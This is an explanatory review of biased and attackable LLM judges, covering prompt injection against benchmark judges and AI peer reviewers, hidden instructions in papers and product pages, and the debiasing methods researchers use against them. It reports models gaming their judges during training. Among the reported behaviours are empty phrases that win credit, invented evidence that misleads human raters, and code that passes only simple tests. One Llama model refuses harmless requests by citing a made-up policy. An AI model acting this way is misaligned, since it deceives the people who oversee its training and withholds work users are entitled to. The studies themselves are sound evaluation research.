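Adding headings to a weak answer exploits a bias, because the judge still compares the two answers but gives the headings too much weight. In a different kind of attack, called prompt injection, the answer contains text that the judge mistakes for part of its own task, such as an order to give full marks.

A judge that resists one kind of attack can still fall for another. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this with "null models", programs that give the same answer to every question. The first answers they tried mostly praised themselves or claimed to meet the judging criteria. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4, acting as the judge, chose these answers less than 1% of the time. An answer that simply ordered the judge to pick it did no better.

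The researchers then wrote a constant answer that imitated the layout of the judge's prompt, including a fake question and two empty replies. Its win rate was 76.8%. Adding a meaningless string of characters, found by automated search, raised this to 86.5%. The best verified model on the leaderboard had a win rate of 57.5%.

GPT-4 had apparently mistaken the fake question and replies for the real ones. Both fake replies were empty and equally good, so when the null model's answer came second, GPT-4's position bias, a preference for whichever reply came first, decided the verdict. The researchers had arranged the fake replies so that this bias favoured the null model.

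AlpacaEval's correction for length also helped the null model. The benchmark adjusts win rates because its judge favours long answers. The null model's answer was short, so the adjustment raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

The same approach matched or beat the best models on two other benchmarks, scoring 83.0 against 82.6 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 against 8.96 on MT-Bench. The researchers didn't use the benchmarks' questions to design the attack, so keeping the questions secret would not have stopped it. All these results come from using a 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge and don't show how a 2026 judge would respond.

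### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* reports that in 2025, reporters for Nikkei Asia found 17 preprints containing hidden requests for favourable reviews. The requests were in white text on a white background, so a person would not see them, but a program extracting the text would pass them on to a language model. The Decoder reports that most of the papers came from computer science departments at 14 universities in eight countries.

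Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, tested whether such requests work. They hid instructions taken from real manuscripts in 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, and had five language models rate each paper from 1 to 10. In a second test, the model that had reviewed a paper used its review to improve the hidden instruction, for up to three rounds.

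| AI reviewer | No instruction | Most effective fixed instruction | Most effective refined instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.06 | 9.86 | 10.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.03 | 8.94 | 9.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.07 | 9.61 | 9.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.38 | 7.84 | 8.83 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 6.97 | 6.99 |

The human reviewers' average rating was 5.12, so every model gave higher ratings on average than people did, even without an instruction. The effect of an instruction depended heavily on its wording. The simplest one left the ratings by Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 almost unchanged, while a detailed outline of the desired review worked best on GPT-5. The attack also depends on how the system reads the file, because a system that looks at images of the pages would not receive the white text.

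Some AI reviewers are so lenient that asking them for praise can barely raise their scores. Keuper (2025) found in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* that simple instructions could raise acceptance to 100%, but many models already accepted over 95% of papers without them. In a small test in *Publish to Perish* (2025), GPT-4o gave average ratings of 8.3 and 8 to two papers that ICLR had rejected, and a hidden request for a positive review made no clear difference.

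A hidden instruction is more revealing when it tells the model to do the opposite of what it would otherwise do. In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) asked four chatbots whether to accept each of 180 medical manuscripts. They then hid an instruction to recommend the opposite, and 84.4% of the recommendations changed. DeepSeek-V3 changed all of its recommendations and Claude Opus 4 changed 57.2%.

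Most of these instructions demanded rejection, because the chatbots had first recommended acceptance in 643 of 720 cases. The demand for rejection worked in 550 of those 643 cases (86%). In the other 77 cases, the instruction demanded acceptance, which is what a manuscript's authors would want, and it worked in 58 (75%). The 75% may be too high, because the chatbots seldom rejected anything and might have changed some of the 77 to acceptance even without an instruction. The study did not resubmit unchanged manuscripts to check.

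Tomazini and colleagues also told the chatbots to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript. They conclude that this warning made little difference, since 76.8% of recommendations still changed. However, demands for acceptance worked in only 40% of cases, compared with 81% for demands for rejection. DeepSeek-V3 reported the hidden instruction in 61% of manuscripts but still changed its recommendation in 99%, so noticing the instruction was not enough to resist it.

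A hidden instruction can also make a reviewer overlook errors. In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in a urology paper and gave it to three small, older models. Hidden praise reduced the share of reviews that found all the flaws in the methods section from 56% to 26%. When the prompt asked for strict criticism, two of the three models still recommended acceptance every time.

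*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) describes an informal test with a different result. Hidden text changed nothing when the user explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments. The two results are compatible because hidden text can influence a strict reviewer's choice between acceptance and rejection, but a request for only criticism doesn't involve that choice.

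### Product descriptions and job applications

Online sellers have a similar incentive when shoppers ask a chatbot what to buy. Search Engine Journal's *How Much Can We Influence AI Responses?* describes E-GEO, a study by Bagga and colleagues at Columbia University that used over 7,000 shopping queries and 50,000 Amazon listings. One model rewrote a product's description, GPT-4o ranked the product against its competitors, and the results guided the next rewrite.

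The process repeatedly produced longer, more persuasive descriptions that contained no new facts. These beat the originals about 90% of the time. A style developed on home goods worked almost as well on electronics (88%) and clothing (87%), so sellers would not need to know much about their market to use it. It might not work on judges newer than GPT-4o, since they penalise padding. But a seller could run the same trial and error on a newer model to find out which descriptions it rates highly.

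Search Engine Journal also describes research in which sellers planted instructions on their pages telling the model to recommend their product. A shopper who saw such an instruction would recognise it as manipulation, whereas a wordy description looks like ordinary advertising.

Job applicants can benefit from a bias without knowing that it exists. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common and had several language models produce their own versions. When the models judged the résumés, most strongly preferred their own version to the human one. The measured bias ranged from 67% to 82% across major models, after controlling for content quality.

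The researchers then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

Applicants may not always need to use the employer's exact model to benefit. GPT-4o strongly preferred its own résumés to human ones, but did not consistently prefer them to résumés by other models. It may therefore favour the style of language models in general. DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, clearly favoured its own résumés over those by Llama 3.3 70B and, to a lesser extent, over GPT-4o's. With such a judge, applicants would gain from guessing which model the employer uses, regardless of their ability to do the job.

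### How training amplifies a bias

A model in training doesn't need to know anything about the judge. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), it writes several answers to the same question, and the judge scores each one. The training program then calculates each answer's advantage, which shows how far its score lies above or below the group's average:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

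The program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

When the answers are otherwise equal, a tiny bias in the judge affects the model's training as much as a large one. Suppose the model writes eight equally good answers about bread, and one has headings. The judge gives that answer 7.1 and the others 7. The average is 7.0125 and the standard deviation is about 0.035, so the advantage of the answer with headings, which is its distance from the average in standard deviations, is about 2.5. If the judge had given it 9 instead, the advantage would be the same, because a larger bonus increases the standard deviation in proportion.

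A small bonus has less influence within each group when the answers differ in quality, as they usually do. But the bonus always pushes in the same direction, while random scoring errors tend to cancel out over thousands of groups. Adding headings is also much easier for the model than giving better advice.

After the first adjustment, the model uses headings slightly more often. More groups then contain an answer with headings, so the judge rewards headings more often and the model uses them even more. The incentive to add headings fades only when almost every answer has them, because the bonus then raises the group's average too.

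Researchers call it reward hacking when the judge's scores rise without a matching improvement in quality. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) contrasts this with a fixed bias. A judge that is always one point too generous shifts every score equally, which can't make scores rise while true quality falls. That happens only if the model being trained changes what it writes.

Repeated selection can have the same effect without such training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes self-improving agents, which try changes to themselves and use a judge's score to measure progress. One change had no real content but suited the judge's phrasing, and the score went up.

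### From a few biased examples to a habit

Zhang and colleagues traced a formatting bias from the training data to the finished model. They started with preference data from which they had removed all answers with lists, then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the other did not. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51.0% to 77.5%. The same share of pairs favouring bold type raised its preference for bold from 57.5% to 88.0%.

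The researchers then used biased reward models to train language models, which began to use more bold type and lists. The effect was stronger in online training, where the reward model scores fresh answers as the language model changes, than in offline training, where it scores one batch of answers at the start. One round of online training on 20,000 questions produced about as much formatting as offline training on 60,000, and further rounds added more. This fits the feedback described above, since fresh answers already contain the formatting that the previous round rewarded.

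Removing the formatted examples from the reward model's data did not stop a language model trained with that reward model from using more bold type and lists than before.

### Which weakness a model finds first

Training can also produce answers with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a model on questions with known answers, using Qwen2.5-72B to compare each reply with the known answer. The model stopped solving the problems and wrote only short phrases that normally introduce a solution, which the judge kept accepting as correct.

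Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such phrases and symbols on other judges. On one set of general questions, the most effective one fooled Llama 3 70B in 80% of cases and GPT-4o in 29%, but Claude 4 Sonnet in 4% and OpenAI's o1 in 3%. The phrases and symbols work even though the judge is given the right answer, so a reference answer does not prevent the error if the judge fails to check whether the reply contains an answer.

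A weakness does no harm in training if the model never stumbles on it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which weakness a model would exploit first by multiplying two rates:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts

If a model generates 256 answers per training step, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time produces about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that appears in only 0.2% of answers but fools the judge 90% of the time produces about 0.5. The model should therefore learn to exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

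In the main experiments, models exploited a weakness in 12 of 36 runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the pattern that fooled the judge most often came first in only 6. In four further runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a rule, and the model exploited another. In three runs with only two patterns, the second later replaced the first. Once most answers in a group contain the first pattern, it no longer raises an answer's score above the group's average, but a pattern that the judge accepts more often still does.

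All the exploitation occurred on hard questions. If the judge accepts only one of eight answers, that answer's advantage is about 2.5, but if it accepts six, each accepted answer's advantage is only about 0.5. Training therefore reinforces an empty phrase that the judge wrongly accepts most strongly on questions the model can't yet solve.

Lyu and colleagues first taught the model to produce the patterns occasionally, because only 19 of its 174,760 original answers contained any of them. Without this preparation, no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps. The model was also small, with 1.5 billion parameters. In practice, models may therefore learn to exploit empty phrases only rarely and by chance, whereas headings and lists are common in chatbots' answers from the start, so training has many more chances to reward them.

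Wang and colleagues studied biases closer to ordinary writing. They gave a judge an artificial preference, a 0.5-point bonus for certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a particular format, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to maximize the judge's scores on two kinds of task. In six of eight settings, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stagnated or fell. The bonus was large, since the researchers counted any score above 0.5 as completing the task. The result is weak evidence of whether a slight preference would do as much damage.

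The model began exploiting biases earlier when the features the judge favoured were more common in good answers. In the tests on following instructions, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers, and the model began to exploit them around step 116. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, and the model began to exploit it only around step 478. This pattern makes the problem harder to notice early, because use of the favoured feature and answer quality may rise together at first.

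After training with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus. The damage was easy to miss on general benchmarks, however. When Wang and colleagues used the bonus in training on instructions, the model's score did not fall on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers. They suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the preferences the model had learned to satisfy.

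### Human raters under time pressure

Human raters can also reward the wrong thing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using a reward based on human judgment. People judged whether a model's answers were correct before and after this training. They had three minutes for a question about a long text and ten minutes for a computer program.

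Training raised the raters' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved the accuracy of the answers. The share of wrong answers that the raters accepted rose by 24 points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programs. In the reading task, the model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

In the programming task, raters usually tried only two or three simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues imitated them by rewarding any program that passed its two simplest tests. The model learned to write programs that passed the simple tests but failed others, and its code became harder to read. It did this without being told to deceive anyone, because the reward was the same for a correct program as for one whose faults a hurried rater would miss.

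Both models had about 7 billion parameters, and the raters had limited time. The study therefore doesn't show how easily a trained model would mislead an expert who had a whole day, but many people who rate answers for AI companies also work quickly.

### Rubrics and partial credit

Splitting quality into separate criteria doesn't remove the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to satisfy detailed rubrics for medical and scientific questions. They checked the judge's verdicts with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that all three panel models rejected.

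With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the share of apparent progress that was false rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not increase over time.

Most of the judges' mistakes were failures to read carefully. The judges gave credit when an answer met only one of two requirements, only implied the required statement, or covered the right topic without making the right point. As defined earlier, these are judgment errors rather than biases, but training exploits both in the same way because it responds only to the score.

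A careful judge can still reward the wrong things if the rubric is incomplete. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but preferred the answers from before training when they didn't. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate, concise and relevant. A model can satisfy a criterion such as "mentions side effects" by adding a sentence, and the rubric may not penalise false statements the model adds in doing so.

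### Models that fool stronger judges

Many of these studies detect reward hacking by comparing the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* found that this check failed. It trained models against judges of various sizes and used GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality. When the training judge gave a score straight away, the familiar pattern appeared at every judge size, with the training judge's scores rising and GPT-OSS-120B's eventually falling.

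Both scores rose with judges that reasoned before scoring, but when the researchers read the answers of a trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they found that it was refusing harmless requests. Asked for an essay about habits that lead to success, it claimed that a policy prohibited such essays, invented the policy's text, and added an assessment praising its own refusal. The same strategy appeared throughout the 100 or so answers they inspected. They rewrote the judging prompt several times to target this strategy, but GPT-OSS-120B still failed to recognise it.

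The strategy also worked on a judge not used in training. On Arena-Hard's creative writing questions, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the small model above Gemini 2.5. Models trained from two other starting points did not do nearly as well, so the training does not always produce this result.

These answers combined self-praise with text that the judge mistook for part of its instructions. No attacker wrote them; the models learned both exploits through training. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, had also supplied the reasoning examples from which the training judges learned, and when the researchers left out those examples, the trained models no longer fooled it. A stronger judge is therefore a weak check if the training judge has learned from it. In this case, people found the problem only by reading the answers.

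## Methods that make judges less biased

Developers can reduce a judge's bias by changing its prompt, training it differently or correcting its verdicts afterwards. They can change the prompt of any model, but training requires access to the model's weights, and correction requires many past verdicts and sometimes human votes to compare them with. Each method may reduce only the biases its developers had in mind, and may also remove a preference that people really hold, such as one for numbered steps in instructions.

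### Instructions, rubrics and reasoning

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore a cue. This covers only cues the developer has thought of, and it often fails even on those. The typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested had a position bias even when told to ignore the order, and a similar warning gave Tomazini and colleagues' AI reviewers only limited protection against hidden text. Soumik recommends telling judges to disregard formatting, but did not test this.

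A rubric instead lists what should count. In Soumik's version, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. It then gives its verdict separately, so it can still choose the answer with the lower total. In the bread example, having to score accuracy might lead a judge to notice that answer B is wrong about the fridge, but headings could still raise B's clarity score.

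Another prompt has the judge write an analysis before it decides. Like the rubric, this takes only one request, although the judge writes more text. Judging the two answers in both orders takes two requests. Soumik kept the verdict if the same answer won both times and otherwise recorded a tie.

### Nine set-ups on five judges

Soumik compared nine set-ups on five judges from 2024 and 2025. The baseline was a minimal prompt. The other eight were a rubric, step-by-step reasoning, judging each pair in both orders, a reference answer, repeated verdicts from one model, a panel of different models, and two combinations of these methods. The table shows how often the judges agreed with human votes on 400 MT-Bench comparisons under the baseline and four of the other set-ups.

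| Judge | Minimal prompt | Rubric | Reasoning | Both orders | Rubric, reasoning and both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 68.2% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 58.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 66.5% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 66.7% | 65.5% |

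Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined prompt did best, and its kappa rose from 0.416 to 0.549. It cost about 0.1 cents per verdict, while Claude Sonnet 4 with the same prompt cost about 1.5 cents and agreed with people slightly less often.

Testing four remedies on five judges gives 20 comparisons with the baseline. If none of the remedies worked, about one comparison would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. Soumik therefore used the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails.

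Three gains remained statistically significant after this correction in the main analysis, a regression that allows for some comparisons being harder than others. The combined prompt gained 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and reasoning alone gained 7.3 for Claude. Claude's gain from reasoning alone was no longer significant under McNemar's test on the same verdicts, so the two gains from the combined prompt have the strongest support. Llama's 4.5-point gain from the combined prompt was not significant after correction in either analysis. With 400 comparisons, the study could reliably detect only gains of at least 4 or 5 points, so GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro may have had smaller gains that it missed.

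### Gains that come from ties

Part of Gemini 2.5 Flash's improvement probably comes from declaring more ties. It declared a tie in 4% of comparisons with the minimal prompt and 16% with the combined one, while humans labeled 24% as ties. When a verdict depends on the order of the answers, the answers are often close in quality, so a tie is a sensible guess. Claude's gain needs another explanation, because the combined prompt reduced its share of ties from 24% to 12%.

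Soumik also used 200 comparisons from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing, so a tie is always wrong. Asking in both orders lowered accuracy by 11.1 points for GPT-4o, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.5 for Llama, and all three drops remained significant after the correction. The combined prompt had helped Llama on MT-Bench, but on LLMBar it lowered Llama's accuracy by 13 points and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by only 1 point.

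Reasoning alone did better on LLMBar, raising Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87% and making no judge worse, so it is the safer choice for tests with clear right answers. Asking in both orders still helps find unreliable verdicts, because a verdict that changes with the order was partly luck even when it was correct.

### More agreement, same bias

A prompt can bring a judge closer to people overall without reducing a particular bias. On Soumik's style score, 1 means always choosing markdown. Reasoning lowered the score from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The combined prompt barely changed Gemini's score, at 0.74, and raised Claude's to 0.73, even though it improved Claude's agreement with people more than any other prompt did. The two people who judged a sample of the same pairs had a score of 0.14.

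The preference for longer answers even grew in four of the five judges:

| Judge | Minimal prompt | Reasoning | Combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Each score comes from only 50 pairs, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. The rubric's completeness criterion might lead judges to reward extra text, but it can't be the whole cause, because GPT-4o's score rose almost as much with reasoning alone.

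Showing the judge the answers in both orders is the most precise of these remedies. It removes no preference that people would want to keep, since nobody has a good reason to prefer whichever answer comes first, but it doesn't reduce biases about headings or citations. Reasoning doesn't target any one bias and could in principle reduce biases that nobody has identified, but in practice its effect is uneven. For example, Xu and colleagues found that it hardly protected GPT-4.1 against notes about bad reviews.

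### Training on misleading examples

Zhou and colleagues tried to remove bias from the judge itself. They started with ordinary training data, which pairs a better and a worse answer to each question, and had GPT-4o write additional worse answers that contained a subtle error and a feature that biased judges favor. For a user who asks "What's 2 plus 2 but spooky", the better answer is 4 in a spooky voice. The misleading answer claims that the result is "undoubtedly" 666, a number "universally recognized" as eerie. If a judge favors this answer because it sounds confident, training will correct it. For other biases, such as favoring an answer because of its position, the researchers instead changed the order of the answers or the text around them.

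GPT-4o then checked whether the better answer in each new example was still better, and discarded the 11.9% of examples where it was not. In one discarded example, the user wanted an argument, and the supposedly worse answer had become a well-organised guide to debating that was more useful than the other answer. Without this check, training would have penalised the judge for correctly preferring a well-structured answer.

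Judges that write text were first trained on a small set of examples with reasoning written by GPT-4o. They were then trained by reinforcement learning to judge pairs, earning one point for each correct verdict and losing half a point for output in the wrong format. Training on the examples alone hardly reduced bias, so most of the improvement came from the reinforcement learning.

Reward models give only a score, so Zhou and colleagues trained them by contrastive learning, which compares the better answer with several worse ones at once:

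loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s⁻/τ) + Σ exp(s̃ᵢ/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the score of the better answer, s⁻ that of the ordinary worse answer and s̃ᵢ that of each misleading one. The constant τ, set to 0.5, controls how strongly differences in score affect the loss. If the better answer about bread scores 2, a plain wrong answer scores 1 and a wrong answer with headings also scores 2, the loss is 0.76. If the score of the answer with headings falls to 0, the loss drops to 0.14. Training reduces the loss, so the model learns to score misleading answers lower.

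The table shows the results on JudgeBiasBench. The bias sensitivity rate is the share of correct verdicts that became wrong when the researchers added a cue.

| Judge | Training | Bias sensitivity rate | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, pairs with cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, writing text | None | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, writing text | Ordinary examples | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
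| Qwen2.5-7B, writing text | With misleading examples | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | Ordinary examples | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | With misleading examples | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | Ordinary examples | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | With misleading examples | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% |

The reward models trained on ordinary examples used an older objective that compares two answers at a time. Adding the misleading examples without changing the objective reduced the Qwen reward model's rate from 33.3% to 14.4%, so the examples matter far more than the contrastive formula.

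### Ignoring a cue or punishing it

After this training, all three judges were 5 to 7 points more accurate on pairs with cues than on the original pairs. A judge that ignored the cues should do about equally well on both. In the training data, GPT-4o had emphasised the cue only in worse answers, so the judges may have learned to treat headings or confident wording as a sign of a bad answer. In most of the benchmark, the cue is also on the worse answer, so a judge that makes this mistake scores higher.

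Some of the rise could instead come from clumsy rewrites, which can make a bad answer easier to reject. Putting the cue on the better answer would help separate the two explanations, because a judge that had learned to penalize headings would then do worse. Such a judge might also mark down an answer whose user had asked for headings. Until someone runs that test, the low rates are good evidence that misleading answers no longer fool these judges, but weaker evidence that the judges are unbiased.

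The training examples covered the same kinds of bias as the benchmark, so the training may not help with other biases. A comparison with OffsetBias, an older training set of wrong answers that are superficially appealing, suggests that general examples transfer poorly. With the older objective, OffsetBias reduced the Qwen reward model's rate from 33.3% to only 29.6%, while the targeted examples reduced it to 14.4%.

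Adding more misleading examples can make a judge less accurate without reducing its bias. With one misleading example for every four ordinary ones, the text-writing judge scored 0.7 to 3.7 points lower on four general tests of judging than with none. With equal numbers of both, its agreement with the correct labels on one of these tests, RMB, fell from 60.7% to 53.2%, and its bias was no lower. The method also needs the model's weights, so outside developers can't apply it to closed judges such as GPT-6.1 Sol. It requires suitable hardware too (Zhou and colleagues used eight A100 graphics processors).

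### Consistency between scores and comparisons

A judge can also give inconsistent verdicts when the evaluation format changes. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3 scored one shortened sentence 8 and another 6, but called them a tie when comparing them directly.

Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter judge in three stages. It first learned to apply a written rubric. It then learned from pairs of judgments to prefer the one that ignored answer order, length, formatting, reasoning style and which model wrote the answer. Finally, it was rewarded when its comparisons agreed with the scores for the same answers.

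The judge's agreement with human labels on one test set rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Without the stage aimed at bias, agreement was 75.7%, so that stage added only about one point. It added between 1 and 3.5 points on two other test sets. The finished judge's scores matched its comparisons in 65.5% of cases, up from 60.6% for the original model, but still contradicted them in about a third.

*FairJudge* measured agreement and consistency, not how often a single cue changes a verdict, so it is weaker evidence about bias than the tests on JudgeBiasBench. The preferred judgments used in training also came from a stronger judge. If that judge favors bullet points more than people do, the model trained on its judgments can learn the same preference. The closer match with human labels does suggest that training didn't make the model ignore much that people care about.

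### Subtracting the effect of length

Developers can also correct a judge's results without changing the judge. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) did this for AlpacaEval, where a judge compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. They estimated what each model's win rate would be if its answers were the same length as the baseline's.

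Their regression predicts the judge's verdict from three terms:

P(model wins) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(d/s) + ψγ)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The model's advantage over the baseline is θ, and d is the difference in length between the two answers. Dividing d by its standard deviation s and applying tanh limits the influence of very large differences. The weight φ shows how strongly length affects the verdict, and the term ψγ accounts for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the formula to the judge's verdicts, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate.

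Suppose that θ is −0.4, φ is 1, the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and all instructions are equally hard. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the judge prefers the model with probability σ(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%. Without the length term, the probability falls to σ(−0.4), or 40%, so the model was winning only because its answers were longer.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be brief or detailed. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% for brief answers to 64.3% for detailed ones. The correction narrowed that range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the correlation between the resulting model ranking and Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

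The correction takes almost no extra work because it reuses existing verdicts. It also doesn't depend on judges preferring long answers. If a judge penalises padding, as those of 2026 do, the estimated φ can be negative, which reverses the direction of the correction.

A developer could try to exploit the length correction by shortening a model's answers to questions it handles badly. The regression would then attribute the poor results to length and raise the model's win rate. Dubois and colleagues limited the size of the length coefficient φ to prevent this, but the correction still helped the later null model, which gave the same short answer to every question.

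### Controlling for style in human votes

The same approach works for other features that a program can count. LMSYS (2024), the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, added style to the Bradley-Terry regression, which turns votes between pairs of models into a ranking:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …)

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, each z is a difference in style between their answers, and each w is the weight of that difference. The first version counted length, headings, bold text and lists. LMArena, which later ran the site, reports that the ranking changed once the regression controlled for length and markdown.

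The method corrects only for features that someone has chosen to count. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes how the site later added emojis and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another ranking based on human votes, which also controls for how long an answer takes to load. None of these regressions would correct for an invented citation or a hint about the author's gender.

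The votes on these sites come from people, so the correction removes real human preferences. Some voters may have been impressed by bold type, but others may have found the formatted answer easier to use. Similarly, if a model's longer answers win because they contain more useful information, the regression attributes part of this to length and subtracts it. AlpacaEval's designers at first did not correct for length because the data they analysed showed similar biases in people. The leaderboard later showed that models could gain from the judge's biases in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

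One solution is to subtract only the part of the effect that people don't share. In the example above, suppose length has a weight of 0.3 in human votes, compared with 1 for the judge. The length term then shrinks from 0.76 to 0.23 instead of disappearing, and the model's win rate becomes σ(−0.4 + 0.23), or 46%, rather than 40%.

HUB-J, the method in *Auditing the Judge* that looks for biases where judges and people disagree, comes close to this. It estimates how strongly each bias affects the judge, then removes the effect by regression. It doesn't need a list of known biases, and it is less likely to remove a preference that the judge and people share equally. In the paper's tests, it consistently reduced the number of verdicts that biases reversed. It could still remove too much if people like lists and the judge favors them more strongly, unless the correction keeps the part of the preference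 that people share.

### Correcting confidence in many groups at once

CaLLM, the method in *A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), corrects a judge's confidence in each verdict. A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often people agree with it. For example, when it is 70% confident that the first answer is better, people should prefer that answer 70% of the time.

A judge can pass this test and still be biased. Suppose it is 70% confident that the first answer is better in each of 200 comparisons, and people prefer that answer in 140 of them. They prefer it in 55 of the 100 comparisons where it is the longer answer, and in 85 of the 100 where it is the shorter one. The judge is 15 points too confident in long answers and 15 points not confident enough in short ones, but the two errors cancel out in the total.

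Multicalibration requires the judge's confidence to be right within every group, and at every level of confidence, at the same time. In the example, it would lower the confidence to 55% when the first answer is longer and raise it to 85% when it is shorter. The paper defines the bias for a group g as the largest remaining gap at any confidence level I:

bias(g) = max over I of | average of (Y − f) in group g at confidence level I |

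Y is 1 if people prefer the first answer and 0 if they don't, and f is the judge's confidence in that answer.

CaLLM doesn't need a list of groups. Its inputs are the judge's confidence and a language model's numerical summary of how the two answers differ. An algorithm searches these numbers for regions where the judge is overconfident or underconfident, using comparisons that people have already judged. CaLLM needs only one verdict per comparison and no access to the judge's weights, so it also works with closed models.

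The researchers tested CaLLM on five sets of human preferences, with an open 30-billion-parameter model as the judge. The median reduction in calibration error was 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for favouring answers from the judge's own model family. The other methods, including asking in both orders and the length correction by Dubois and colleagues, achieved at most 36%, 22% and 31%. CaLLM had the advantage of learning from human votes, but it also beat simpler corrections that learned from the same kind of votes.

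Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average. The correction changes a verdict only when it moves the judge's confidence across 50%. For example, if it changes 10% of verdicts and people agree with 65% of the new ones, they would have agreed with 35% of the old ones. Accuracy then rises by 0.10 × (0.65 − 0.35), or 3 points. The gain is smaller if the corrected confidence is slightly wrong.

### Biases that nobody named

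There is more reason to expect CaLLM to reduce unknown biases than the other methods, because the researchers prove a limit on the bias that can remain in a group they haven't named. Roughly, the limit is low if the numerical summary captures either which comparisons belong to the group or the pattern of the judge's errors. If it captures neither, a bias can remain.

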